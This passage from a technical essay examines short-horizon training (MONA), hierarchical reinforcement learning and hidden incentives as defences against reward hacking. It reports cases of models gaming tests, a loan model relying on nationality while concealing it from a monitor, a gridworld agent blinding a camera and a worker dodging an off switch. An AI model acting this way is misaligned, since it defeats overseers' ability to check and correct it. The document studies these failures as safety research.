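The one-step agent's utility consists only of the immediate reward r_I and the overseer's approval r_A for the present step. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to either reward. The theorem is that this agent has control incentives over s_i and these two rewards, but not over any later state or reward.

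The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already encodes most of the assumptions, so the result depends on the diagram being accurate. The most important assumption is that approval does not depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see what happens before scoring the action, a new chain runs from the action through those later states to r_A, and the incentive to shape the future returns.

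The theorem also covers one decision at a time and treats the agent's later choices as part of the environment. Like the numbered argument, it concerns only what training encourages. The one-step agent still has a control incentive over the approval, because it can gain by making its action look more useful to the overseer than it is.

Removing an incentive also does not guarantee a good result. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem with two paths, in which the rewards are roughly +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower one. An agent that counts one step takes the upper path, for a total reward of 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path, for a total of −91. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path again. A longer horizon can therefore make an agent worse at its task, and a short-sighted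 agent can follow a long-term strategy by accident because its first step looks best. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than a deliberate search for one, but because accidental hacks are possible, they could not prove that short horizons exclude any class of hacks.

### An overseer in place of foresight

A one-step agent with no other help is useless for most long tasks. The parcel robot would receive no reward until its last step, so it would have no reason to take the first. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues, addresses this by also rewarding each action according to the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The training software collects ordinary runs, cuts them into single-step episodes, adds this approval to each step's reward, and applies the usual policy-gradient update.

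Such an agent can outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert could expect to earn from the next state onwards. Maximising r_I + r_A then means choosing the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues show that the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state, measured by the environment's reward, whereas perfect imitation can only match the expert.

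This overseer resembles a manager, since both look ahead for a learner that doesn't and turn what they foresee into a reward the learner gets soon. The most important difference for safety is that the overseer, a person or a trusted model, should approve a step only if they can see why it would help, whereas a learned manager sets whatever subgoals have raised the task return, including ones that nobody understands.

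Suppose the task reward counts boxes pushed into a hole, and a camera ends the run once it detects a box falling in. A manager might learn to order "put a box on that square" because a box there blocks the camera. A worker with a very short horizon would obey, and together they would carry out a multi-step hack. The worker's incentives would be as narrow as the designer intended, but the manager would have found the hack through ordinary long-horizon optimisation.

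Goal reward also differs from approval because it does not depend on whether an action helps with the task. A hierarchy would come closer to MONA if a person or trusted model approved each subgoal before the worker received it, or if the manager learned from approval instead of the task return.

### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two language-model tasks and a gridworld. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

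The first task is the coding exercise described earlier. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model in training, writes ten tests for a programming problem. A second model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes code, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. Long code incurs a small penalty, and the score for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

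Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests score 0.95 and the code then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.85 and the code passes them all. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.6 = 0.695 and trivial ones earn 0.1 × 0.85 + 1 = 1.085. Under one-step training, the choice of tests earns only the first term, so thorough tests earn slightly more than trivial ones (0.095 against 0.085).

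The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, when a problem asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and it earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

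A short horizon explains why the MONA agent had no reason to prefer trivial tests, but not why it preferred good ones. Trivial tests are correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would rate them just as highly. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview that he thought the judge probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being instructed to, and that the model was not inclined to write trivial ones in the first place. The team did not test a judge that scored only correctness. A short-sighted worker's behaviour would likewise depend on its earlier habits and on small preferences in its reward.

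In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. In this invented data set, the sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) gives the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always does. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

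The ordinary agent scored well above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality even though its summaries didn't mention it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change didn't affect its score. Each result held across five random seeds.

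The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried during training.

To check whether this was truly a multi-step hack, they also gave the summaries to a frozen model that had not trained on the task. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well with the ordinary agent's summaries as the agent itself did. Later the agent did better than the frozen model, which suggests its two steps had become coordinated.

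The set-up resembles two subagents, one of which reports to the other. When the first shares in the second's reward, it can learn to pass on information that its instructions forbid. The MONA result may be easier to obtain here than elsewhere because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything relevant without any reward for doing so. The second step still earns reward for picking up any trace of nationality that a summary contains by accident. Lindner told Filan that stronger training might make the model better at picking up such traces.

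### The camera and the boxes

The gridworld makes it possible to vary the horizon. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and should push one of them into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The agent's reward is +1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers' real preference gives +1 for the first box and −1 for each further one.

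Suppose, for illustration, that from some starting position the honest route takes 8 steps, while the hack puts the first box in the hole at step 16 and the second at step 24. The table gives the return for each plan if the agent counts only a certain number of steps and gets no approval.

| Steps counted | One box | Blocked camera, two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
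| 16 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 1.76 |

The hack becomes the better plan only when the horizon is long enough to include the second box. By the designers' preference, the hack is worth 1 − 1 − 0.24 = −0.24.

At a horizon of one step the plans are tied, so the agent's choice depends on approval. Farquhar and colleagues took approval from the value function of an expert policy that pushes in only one box. If the agent steps towards the honest route, the expert needs 7 more steps, so the step is worth −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. If it steps the other way to block the camera, the expert needs 9 more, so the step is worth −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. The expert would never push in a second box, so the value of blocking the camera includes no reward for one.

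The experiment followed this pattern, with short-horizon agents pushing in one box and hacking becoming more common as the horizon grew. The change was gradual because the hack takes fewer steps from some starting positions than from others. The safe horizon also grew as the researchers raised the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. They point out that a designer would not normally know the length of the shortest hack and would have to guess conservatively.

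Random errors in the approval mattered less than the team expected. With noisy approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a range of horizons still produced good performance without hacking. Lindner told Filan this range was something like 5 to 15 steps. More noise raises the lower end, because the agent has to make up for the expert's mistakes, but hardly moves the upper end, which depends on the length of the hack. Lindner also called random noise a fairly benign error. An overseer who consistently favours the first steps of a hack would be a bigger problem, but the experiment did not include one.

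Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks and found the same contrast. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the behaviour. Since the agent had already found the hack, the short horizon must have worked by changing what training rewarded rather than by keeping the agent from discovering the strategy, which makes the result useful evidence for the safety argument.

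### When approval depends on the outcome

Another version of the loan experiment shows how easily the protection can fail. Instead of asking a model to rate the summary, Farquhar and colleagues gave it to a frozen decision-making model and used the reward for that model's decision as approval for the summary. Training still optimised one step at a time, but the hack returned, and the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to rely on nationality, again without mentioning it.

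Freezing the partner removed any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its own later step, but the agent could still gain by influencing the partner. The diagram now had a chain from the summary through the partner's decision to the approval.

The same problem arises if a worker's goal reward depends on later task success. In Hong and colleagues' system, 40% of a subagent's reward depends on whether the orchestrator's final answer is correct. Even if training treated every report as a separate one-step episode, the confident report in the earlier example would still earn more than the cautious one, because a report's reward depends on what the orchestrator does with it. A one-step horizon limits a worker only if the reward for that step does not depend on what happens afterwards.

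A reward can also depend on outcomes without any observation of the current run. Schultink and colleagues' subsidy, for example, comes from value estimates that the manager learned from the task returns of earlier runs. The rest of the current run doesn't affect the worker's reward, so the diagram shows no control incentive there. Yet the worker may behave just like a far-sighted agent. Filan notes that MONA is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning if approval is the value function of the actual reward. In the gridworld, approval based on the value function of the best two-box policy would teach a one-step agent to block the camera.

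Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Hacks that training can reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves afterwards | Very few, but the agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those whose steps look useful to the overseer |
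| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but does not explain |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and checks the result | Those the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Those the simulator can reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

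They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and the approval in their main language-model experiments is of this kind. The frozen partner corresponds to the fourth option. The final-answer term in Hong and colleagues' system belongs at the bottom, because the orchestrator finishes the job and its real result becomes part of the subagent's reward. A reward for reaching a waypoint does not depend on later outcomes, although the manager's choice of waypoint does.

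Filan raises a more general objection, based partly on a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges actions by imagining the future can be fooled when they foresee that an action would lead to high reward but don't foresee the hack that produces it. If they foresaw both, they would reject the action, and if they didn't foresee the reward, they wouldn't approve the action for that reason. Filan's example is an AI that sets up a company or a program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the target will probably be met, but not how.

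Lindner replied that this combination seems unlikely for a person who thinks a plan through, but accepted that a prediction market could produce it. A learned manager seems an even clearer case. Its value estimates can accurately predict that a state leads to high task reward without measuring whether the route there is acceptable. When a designer passes those estimates to the worker, the worker gets the sort of approval Filan worries about.

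### Horizons of several steps

A designer can choose a horizon anywhere between one step and the whole task. Counting the present step as the first, an agent with a horizon of M steps maximises

Σ γ^k · r_I(s_{i+k}, a_{i+k}), for k from 0 to M − 1

plus the overseer's approval at the end of that window.

When the window covers more than one step, rewards beyond it can still affect the agent's actions indirectly. If the parcel robot counts five steps at a time, then at step 10 it counts rewards up to step 14. The best action at step 10 depends on what the policy will do over the next four steps, and training shapes the choice at step 14 using rewards up to step 18. Through these overlapping windows, rewards well past step 14 can influence the action at step 10. Farquhar and colleagues describe such effects as hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising for those rewards directly.

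A worker with a fixed deadline should avoid this problem. If its subtask runs from step 0 to step 49, the return at step 10 covers steps 10 to 49, and the return at step 40 covers steps 40 to 49. Every return ends at step 49, so rewards from after the subtask can't influence the worker through its own later choices. The drawback is that the horizon is longest at the start of the subtask. This also works only if the return stops at the deadline, which is not true of every training method.

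### Costs and later tests

In both language-model experiments, agents trained with MONA received less measured reward but behaved better. When the reward is accurate, however, less reward means worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that baffled expert commentators. An agent that learned only from human approval would probably never have learned to play that move. Filan thinks this example overstates the loss in performance, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements to see how far it could surpass that player. The paper includes no such result, so the size of the loss is largely unknown.

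Farquhar and colleagues wrote that "For current systems, MONA is probably unnecessary", and recommended better monitoring first. They reasoned that developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They were judging the systems of 2025, and expected this to stop being true as systems became more capable. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. If a developer includes a monitor's verdict in the reward and trains over the full horizon, the agent may learn to evade the monitor, as the loan experiment suggests.

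Lindner points out that developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually optimise one response at a time, which is already close to MONA. Lindner suggests letting a research agent work for perhaps an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. Lindner also told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method in more realistic settings but had not managed to.

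Independent evidence is still limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the neural-network version of the gridworld against the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but it is not a new training run at full scale.

Heath then replaced the ideal expert's approval with learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of a hack, and the difference between them served as approval. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from a single random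 seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. Imperfect approval can therefore make MONA much less useful, at least with so little training, but it is still unclear whether hacking would return with more training.

There is even less evidence about teams of workers. Farquhar and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion across auctions, and training on one auction at a time to prevent it. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate under ordinary training, but both methods ended in competitive bidding. The researchers attributed this to the difficult learning set-up and called the results inconclusive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether short horizons would keep several workers from colluding.

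### Hacks within one step

A one-step horizon does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, a model can write good tests and then pass them all without solving the problem, by writing code that lists each test input with its expected output. This happened occasionally, and the team discouraged it with the penalty on long code. Chatbot flattery is another example, because a single response can earn a high rating by telling users what they want to hear.

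Farquhar and colleagues argue that these hacks are easier to deal with, because in a single step an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer and can affect the world less. They describe this as a pragmatic argument, and it depends on what counts as a step, which might be one movement of a robot's joint or an hour of a research agent's work. They advise choosing the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm in a single step.

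For a worker in a hierarchy, this advice applies to the whole subtask. If training adds up goal reward over 50 steps, the worker can learn a strategy that uses all 50, such as dodging the off switch on its way to the landing. An overseer who checks only whether the worker reached the landing would give that run a perfect score.

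## Long subtasks and value estimates that look past the deadline

Limiting a worker's horizon to one subtask makes the horizon short only if the subtask is short and the worker's return ends with the subtask. Neither condition holds reliably. Subtasks tend to get longer as workers improve, and FeUdal Networks, Director and the related system HIRO all train the worker on goal rewards that come long after its current goal has expired.

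### Options and how long they run

The options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999, gives the standard definition of a subtask with an end. An option is a triple

(I, π, β)

where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on arriving in state s. A policy over options chooses an option, the option runs until it stops, and the policy over options chooses again. For the parcel robot, an option called "go down one flight" could start at the top of any staircase and stop with probability 1 at the bottom. It could also have a small chance of stopping on each stair, so that the manager can reconsider.

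Suppose an option continues with the same probability κ in every state. It then lasts 1/(1 − κ) steps on average, which is 50 steps at κ = 0.98. The average is not much of a limit, because about 2% of runs would go on for more than 200 steps. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, also give the length in discounted steps, where later steps count for less:

d = 1 / (1 − γκ)

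At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.98, d is about 34. An option that never stops has κ = 1, so d = 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the discount factor's effective horizon, the total weight that a discounted return gives to all present and future steps.

Under the formula, the worker's horizon depends on where its return ends. If the return ends with the option, discounting and stopping together shorten the horizon to about 34 steps. If the return continues after the option stops, κ has no effect and the horizon goes back to 100 steps.

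### Discounts that outlast the goal

In FeUdal Networks and Director, the worker's effective horizon is much longer than the time its manager plans for each goal:

| System | Goal horizon (steps) | Worker's discount | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight beyond the goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks, most Atari games | 10 | 0.95 | 20 | 60% |
| FeUdal Networks, Montezuma's Revenge | 10 | 0.99 | 100 | 90% |
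| Director | 8 | 0.99 | 100 | 92% |

The last column is γ^K, where K is the goal horizon. For Director, 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92, so if nothing cuts off the return, 92% of its weight falls on steps after the manager has had a chance to change the goal.

A lower discount factor could fix this, but it would also sharply reduce the weight on later steps within the deadline. Putting 95% of the weight on the first 8 steps requires γ ≈ 0.69. A reward on the eighth step would then count for only about 7% as much as one on the first, so a worker that needs eight steps to reach its goal would get little credit for reaching it. With a hard cut-off after 8 steps and γ = 0.99, a reward on the eighth step still counts for 93% as much as one on the first.

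Director's subtasks can also be longer than 8 steps, because the manager can choose goals much further away than that. Hafner and colleagues report that it often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could achieve. In one of the ant mazes, it set several intermediate goals early in training and fewer later, when the worker could reach further ones. A more capable worker therefore ended up with longer subtasks, and nothing in the manager's reward discourages this.

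### What the worker counts when its goal expires

Consider the last step before the manager replaces goal g with a new goal g′. The worker earns a goal reward r and arrives in state s′. Let V(s, g) be the estimated goal reward from state s onwards under goal g. The training software can calculate the return for this step in three ways:

- Cut-off: r
- Same goal: r + γ · V(s′, g)
- Next goal: r + γ · V(s′, g′)

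A cut-off worker gets no credit for anything after the deadline. A same-goal worker learns as if its old order would last indefinitely. A next-goal worker gets credit for rewards it will earn under orders it has not yet received.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, which uses the same-goal method. Its manager expresses goals as changes in position. If a robot is at position 0 and its goal is +5, the target is position 5. When the robot reaches position 2, a fixed rule, h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′, changes the goal to 0 + 5 − 2 = +3, so the target stays the same. The worker's reward is minus the remaining distance, in this case −3. In each step of the worker's training data, HIRO stores the rule's output as the next goal, even if the manager is about to issue a different one.

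This detail is easy to get wrong because the next goal in the paper's loss formula is just g_{t+1}, which at a changeover could also mean the manager's new goal. A programmer who read it that way would build a next-goal worker by changing one stored variable, and might not notice any difference in the robot's scores.

In other respects, HIRO's worker is close to the narrow worker of the safety argument. It receives no task reward, and its goals are raw positions, so the task reward doesn't shape the space in which it measures success, unlike in FeUdal Networks. With this design, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded in 99% of trials in a maze, 92% when it had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A flat agent made almost no progress on these tasks. However, HIRO's worker has a discount factor of 0.99, so its effective horizon is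 about 100 steps.

Director also uses the same-goal method. It cuts its imagined 16-step runs into 8-step pieces, each with one goal, and then adds an estimate of the goal rewards that would follow if that goal stayed in place. Hafner and colleagues do this so that the worker can learn to reach distant goals.

FeUdal Networks, whose manager issues a new goal at every step, uses the next-goal method. Vezhnevets and colleagues define a return that keeps adding up goal rewards when goals change. Each goal reward covers only the last ten goals, so even in the purely feudal version, any reward more than ten steps away depends entirely on goals the manager has yet to set.

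### Influence over the next order

The next-goal method is the only one that rewards the worker for influencing what the manager orders next. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, it creates the chain

worker's action → state at the deadline → manager's next goal → later goal reward

With a cut-off, the worker's utility includes no later reward, so the chain has no endpoint. In the same-goal method, the worker's action affects the estimate of later reward only through the state. The estimate holds the goal fixed, so the manager's choice does not affect it.

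Suppose the manager orders the parcel robot to the landing. If the robot stops at A, in the middle, it earns a goal reward of 1.0. The manager then sends it down a steep flight of stairs, where it can expect another 0.5. If it stops at B, against the wall, it earns only 0.8. But the manager then orders an easy walk along the landing before the stairs, so the robot can expect 1.5. Suppose also that if the original order stayed in place, the later reward would be 0.9 at A and 0.7 at B. With γ = 0.95, the returns are:

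| Method | Stop at A | Stop at B | Worker learns to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Same goal | 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.855 | 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 1.465 | A |
| Next goal | 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.475 | 0.8 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 2.225 | B |

A slightly lower discount factor would not change the next-goal worker's choice, because B is better for it at any γ above 0.2.

Stopping at B delays the parcel, which is bad for both the manager's order and the task. In this respect the next-goal method is worse than adding Q_e, the reward expected after a subroutine ends, which at least makes the worker serve the overall task. Later goal reward favours states that lead to easy orders, whether or not those orders help. The manager might learn to stop giving easy orders to a robot at the wall if they reduced the manager's task reward, but that would take more training. Vezhnevets and colleagues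 did not test whether their worker influences its manager this way.

The same-goal method avoids this incentive but still violates premise 3. A same-goal worker on its way to the landing gains from anything that would help it stay there for another 100 steps, such as a fuller battery. It may also gain from dodging the off switch at the last step of its subtask, because its return includes reward it expects after that step.

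Whether a worker loses reward by being shut down depends on the sign of its goal reward. Director's reward is close to 1 near the goal, so its worker would lose future reward. HIRO's reward is never above zero. If the training software treats a shutdown as the end of the run, with no reward afterwards, HIRO's worker loses nothing by being shut down and may even gain.

The sign of the reward also matters if the subtask ends on success instead of after a fixed time. Hafner and colleagues suggest changing goals as soon as the worker reaches them. A worker that earns positive reward for every step near its goal could then earn more by staying just short of it, even with a cut-off. A designer could prevent this with a reward like HIRO's or a bonus for finishing.

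### Why learned options collapse

Without a penalty, options trained with the option-critic method of Bacon and colleagues tend either to shrink to a single step or to grow until one option runs the entire task. The gradient for the stopping rule helps explain both outcomes.

It depends on the advantage

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

which is the value of continuing with option ω minus the value of letting the manager choose again. A positive advantage makes stopping less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. If the manager always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q available, so the advantage can never be positive. Training then sometimes pushes the option to stop sooner but never pushes it to last longer. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason for the collapse: an agent can solve any such problem optimally by choosing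 single actions, so long options add nothing to the return in the end. When Harb and colleagues trained options on Atari games without a countermeasure, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100%.

The opposite collapse can begin when one option becomes slightly better than the others in most states. If the manager sometimes picks a worse option to explore, V(s) falls below the value of the best option. That option's advantage is then positive, so training makes it last longer. It gets more of the practice and improves further, until it handles the whole task.

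To keep options from shrinking, Harb and colleagues penalize the agent by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches, reasoning that choosing an option takes more computation than continuing with one. The stopping gradient uses A + η, so an option has to be worse than the alternative by more than η before training makes it more likely to stop. Longer options spread the penalty over more steps, at a rate of η/d = (1 − γκ)η per step. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is 0.02 for a one-step option and about 0.0006 for an option with κ = 0.98.

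In the maze-like game Amidar, the resulting options mostly stopped at intersections, where the agent had a real decision to make. In the simpler of two versions of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the final score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. The right cost differs between games because its effect depends on its size relative to the values at stake.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) measured how several costs affect the length of options in a grid of four rooms. All the agents reached the goal every time.

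| Deliberation cost | Mean option length (steps) | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 27 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 30 |
| Falls as the option runs longer | 27.3 | 69 |
| Equal to the option's lead over the best alternative | 3.0 | 19 |

With the penalty that shrinks as an option gets longer, the agent came close to using a single option for the whole task. It switched options only about once per run, and its paths were more than twice as long as with no penalty. The method that Ammoura and colleagues propose, shown in the last row, gave the shortest paths with fairly short options. The 27-step average has a standard deviation of about 17 steps across the ten training runs.

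An option that runs for the whole task is an ordinary long-horizon agent. The manager makes one choice at the start, and the option then does all the planning, trained on the full task return. An option-critic worker already learns from that return. Its one remaining restriction is that control regularly goes back to the manager, and an option that lasts the whole task removes that restriction. When options last one step, the manager in effect picks every action and becomes the long-horizon agent.

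The deliberation cost makes options less likely to collapse to a single step and more likely to expand to the whole task. Designers normally tune it for performance. Ammoura and colleagues' method goes further and lets an option keep control as long as the task reward makes it more valuable than the alternatives. The task reward then determines both how long the subtask lasts and what the worker does in it. A fixed maximum length would stop any option from taking over the task, unless the manager kept choosing the same one.

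### How long language-model subagents run

Language-model subagents rarely have a published step limit, and the available figures measure different things. Moonshot AI's help page for K2.6 lists over 4,000 tool calls per task. If the maximum of 300 subagents shared 4,000 calls equally, each would make about 13. This average doesn't show that subtasks are short, because some subagents may make many more calls than others, and one call can be anything from a quick search to a program that runs for hours.

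METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of the data as of October 2026, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with horizons doubling roughly every 129 days. METR added that model in February, and much stronger ones have come out since. METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new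 set, which includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents are less reliable on research work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. One likely reason for the gap with METR's results is that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real work is messier. But OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs. This job can last as long as the training run, like the earlier example of a subagent that has to keep a server running for a month.

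An orchestrator can therefore already give a subagent work that would take a person a day, and the length of feasible tasks is growing quickly. If training scores such a task only at the end, the optimisation horizon covers every action in it. That could easily be hundreds of steps, rather than the few assumed in Premise 3.

### What limits and checkpoints can restore

The simplest response is to limit how many steps, tokens or hours a worker gets per call. In deployment, this limits what the worker can do before control goes back to the orchestrator, however the worker was trained. But it doesn't remove habits the worker learned by optimizing return over a longer period. A worker trained to build up reserves over 1,000 steps may still start doing so when it has only 50.

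A limit during training can change those habits, but only if the return also stops there. Director's worker trains on pieces of 8 steps, but its effective horizon is about 100 steps because a value estimate accounts for rewards after each piece ends. A designer who wants a short horizon therefore has to check both the length of the runs and what the training code does at the limit.

Even a proper cut-off does little if it comes late. METR's runs all have token and time limits, but according to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. In Farquhar and colleagues' gridworld, a horizon was safe only if it was shorter than the shortest hack.

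Checkpoints can shorten an agent's horizon on a long subtask while still letting it do the whole subtask. A developer could divide a day's work into eight one-hour segments, have an overseer inspect the work after each, and train on each segment's score separately. If the return stops at every checkpoint, the horizon falls from a day to an hour. The overseer also gets seven chances to stop the work before the end. As with MONA's approval, the horizon stays short only if a segment's score does not depend on how later segments turn out.

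Files, notes and running programs can survive a checkpoint, so a worker can still leave something behind for the next segment. With separate returns, training would not reward this, but the worker could do it out of habit from earlier training. An overseer can reduce this risk by deleting whatever the next segment does not need. That's easier for a web search than for a software project, where the accumulated files are the product being built.

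Some jobs are also hard to divide. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An overseer at a checkpoint would have to judge whether half-finished work is heading in the right direction. Automated overseers may struggle with this. Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Humans could inspect the work instead, but having to understand a debugging session every hour would take up much of the time that delegating it was meant to save.

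## Far-sighted behaviour in workers trained on short-term rewards

If a designer closes every leak described so far, the worker earns only goal reward, no task gradient reaches it, its subtasks are short, and its return stops at the deadline. It may still act for the distant future. Developers may keep whichever workers happened to help the whole system, which would preserve far-sighted habits that the workers' own training never rewarded. The worker may also bring such habits from earlier training, and a short-term reward may not remove them.

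### Incentives that a training method hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how selection can undo short-sighted training. One of their examples is a news recommender similar to the click-seeking algorithm of Everitt and colleagues, but scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who uses the site and what they like.

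In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

A worker trained on a one-step return can still get more reward later by preparing for the future. The short return only hides this incentive, and whether it stays hidden depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. A developer can therefore reveal the incentive by changing how training works, without changing any reward.

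### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built very simple "unit tests" to find out which algorithms keep such incentives hidden. In the main one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Its net value is −1/2 + γ, which is positive only if γ is above 1/2. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learners in the test have γ = 0, so they ought to defect every time. The designer wants them to defect, because cooperation would mean that they are giving up reward now to get more later.

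The basic learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. Learners that adjusted this parameter with the simple policy-gradient update almost never ended up cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. Many learners train in parallel, each still with γ = 0. Every T steps, an outer loop compares their latest rewards, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts every learner's settings. The copies include the learned parameters as well as the settings.

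In experiments with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, the agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large. Shorter intervals between comparisons also made cooperation more likely. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent copying gives that learner's behaviour more chances to spread.

The same behaviour appeared in a test without actions or rewards. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed all the variation in the other on the next step. Such a prediction raised the expected squared error on the current step by at least 0.25 but made the next prediction easier. Ordinary training did not lead the learner to make such predictions, while population-based training often did.

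One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts. But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, where it compares rewards from a single step. The researchers hypothesise that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is already collecting the benefit. Steady cooperators earn 0 and steady defectors earn −1/2, so even a one-step comparison can favour cooperators.

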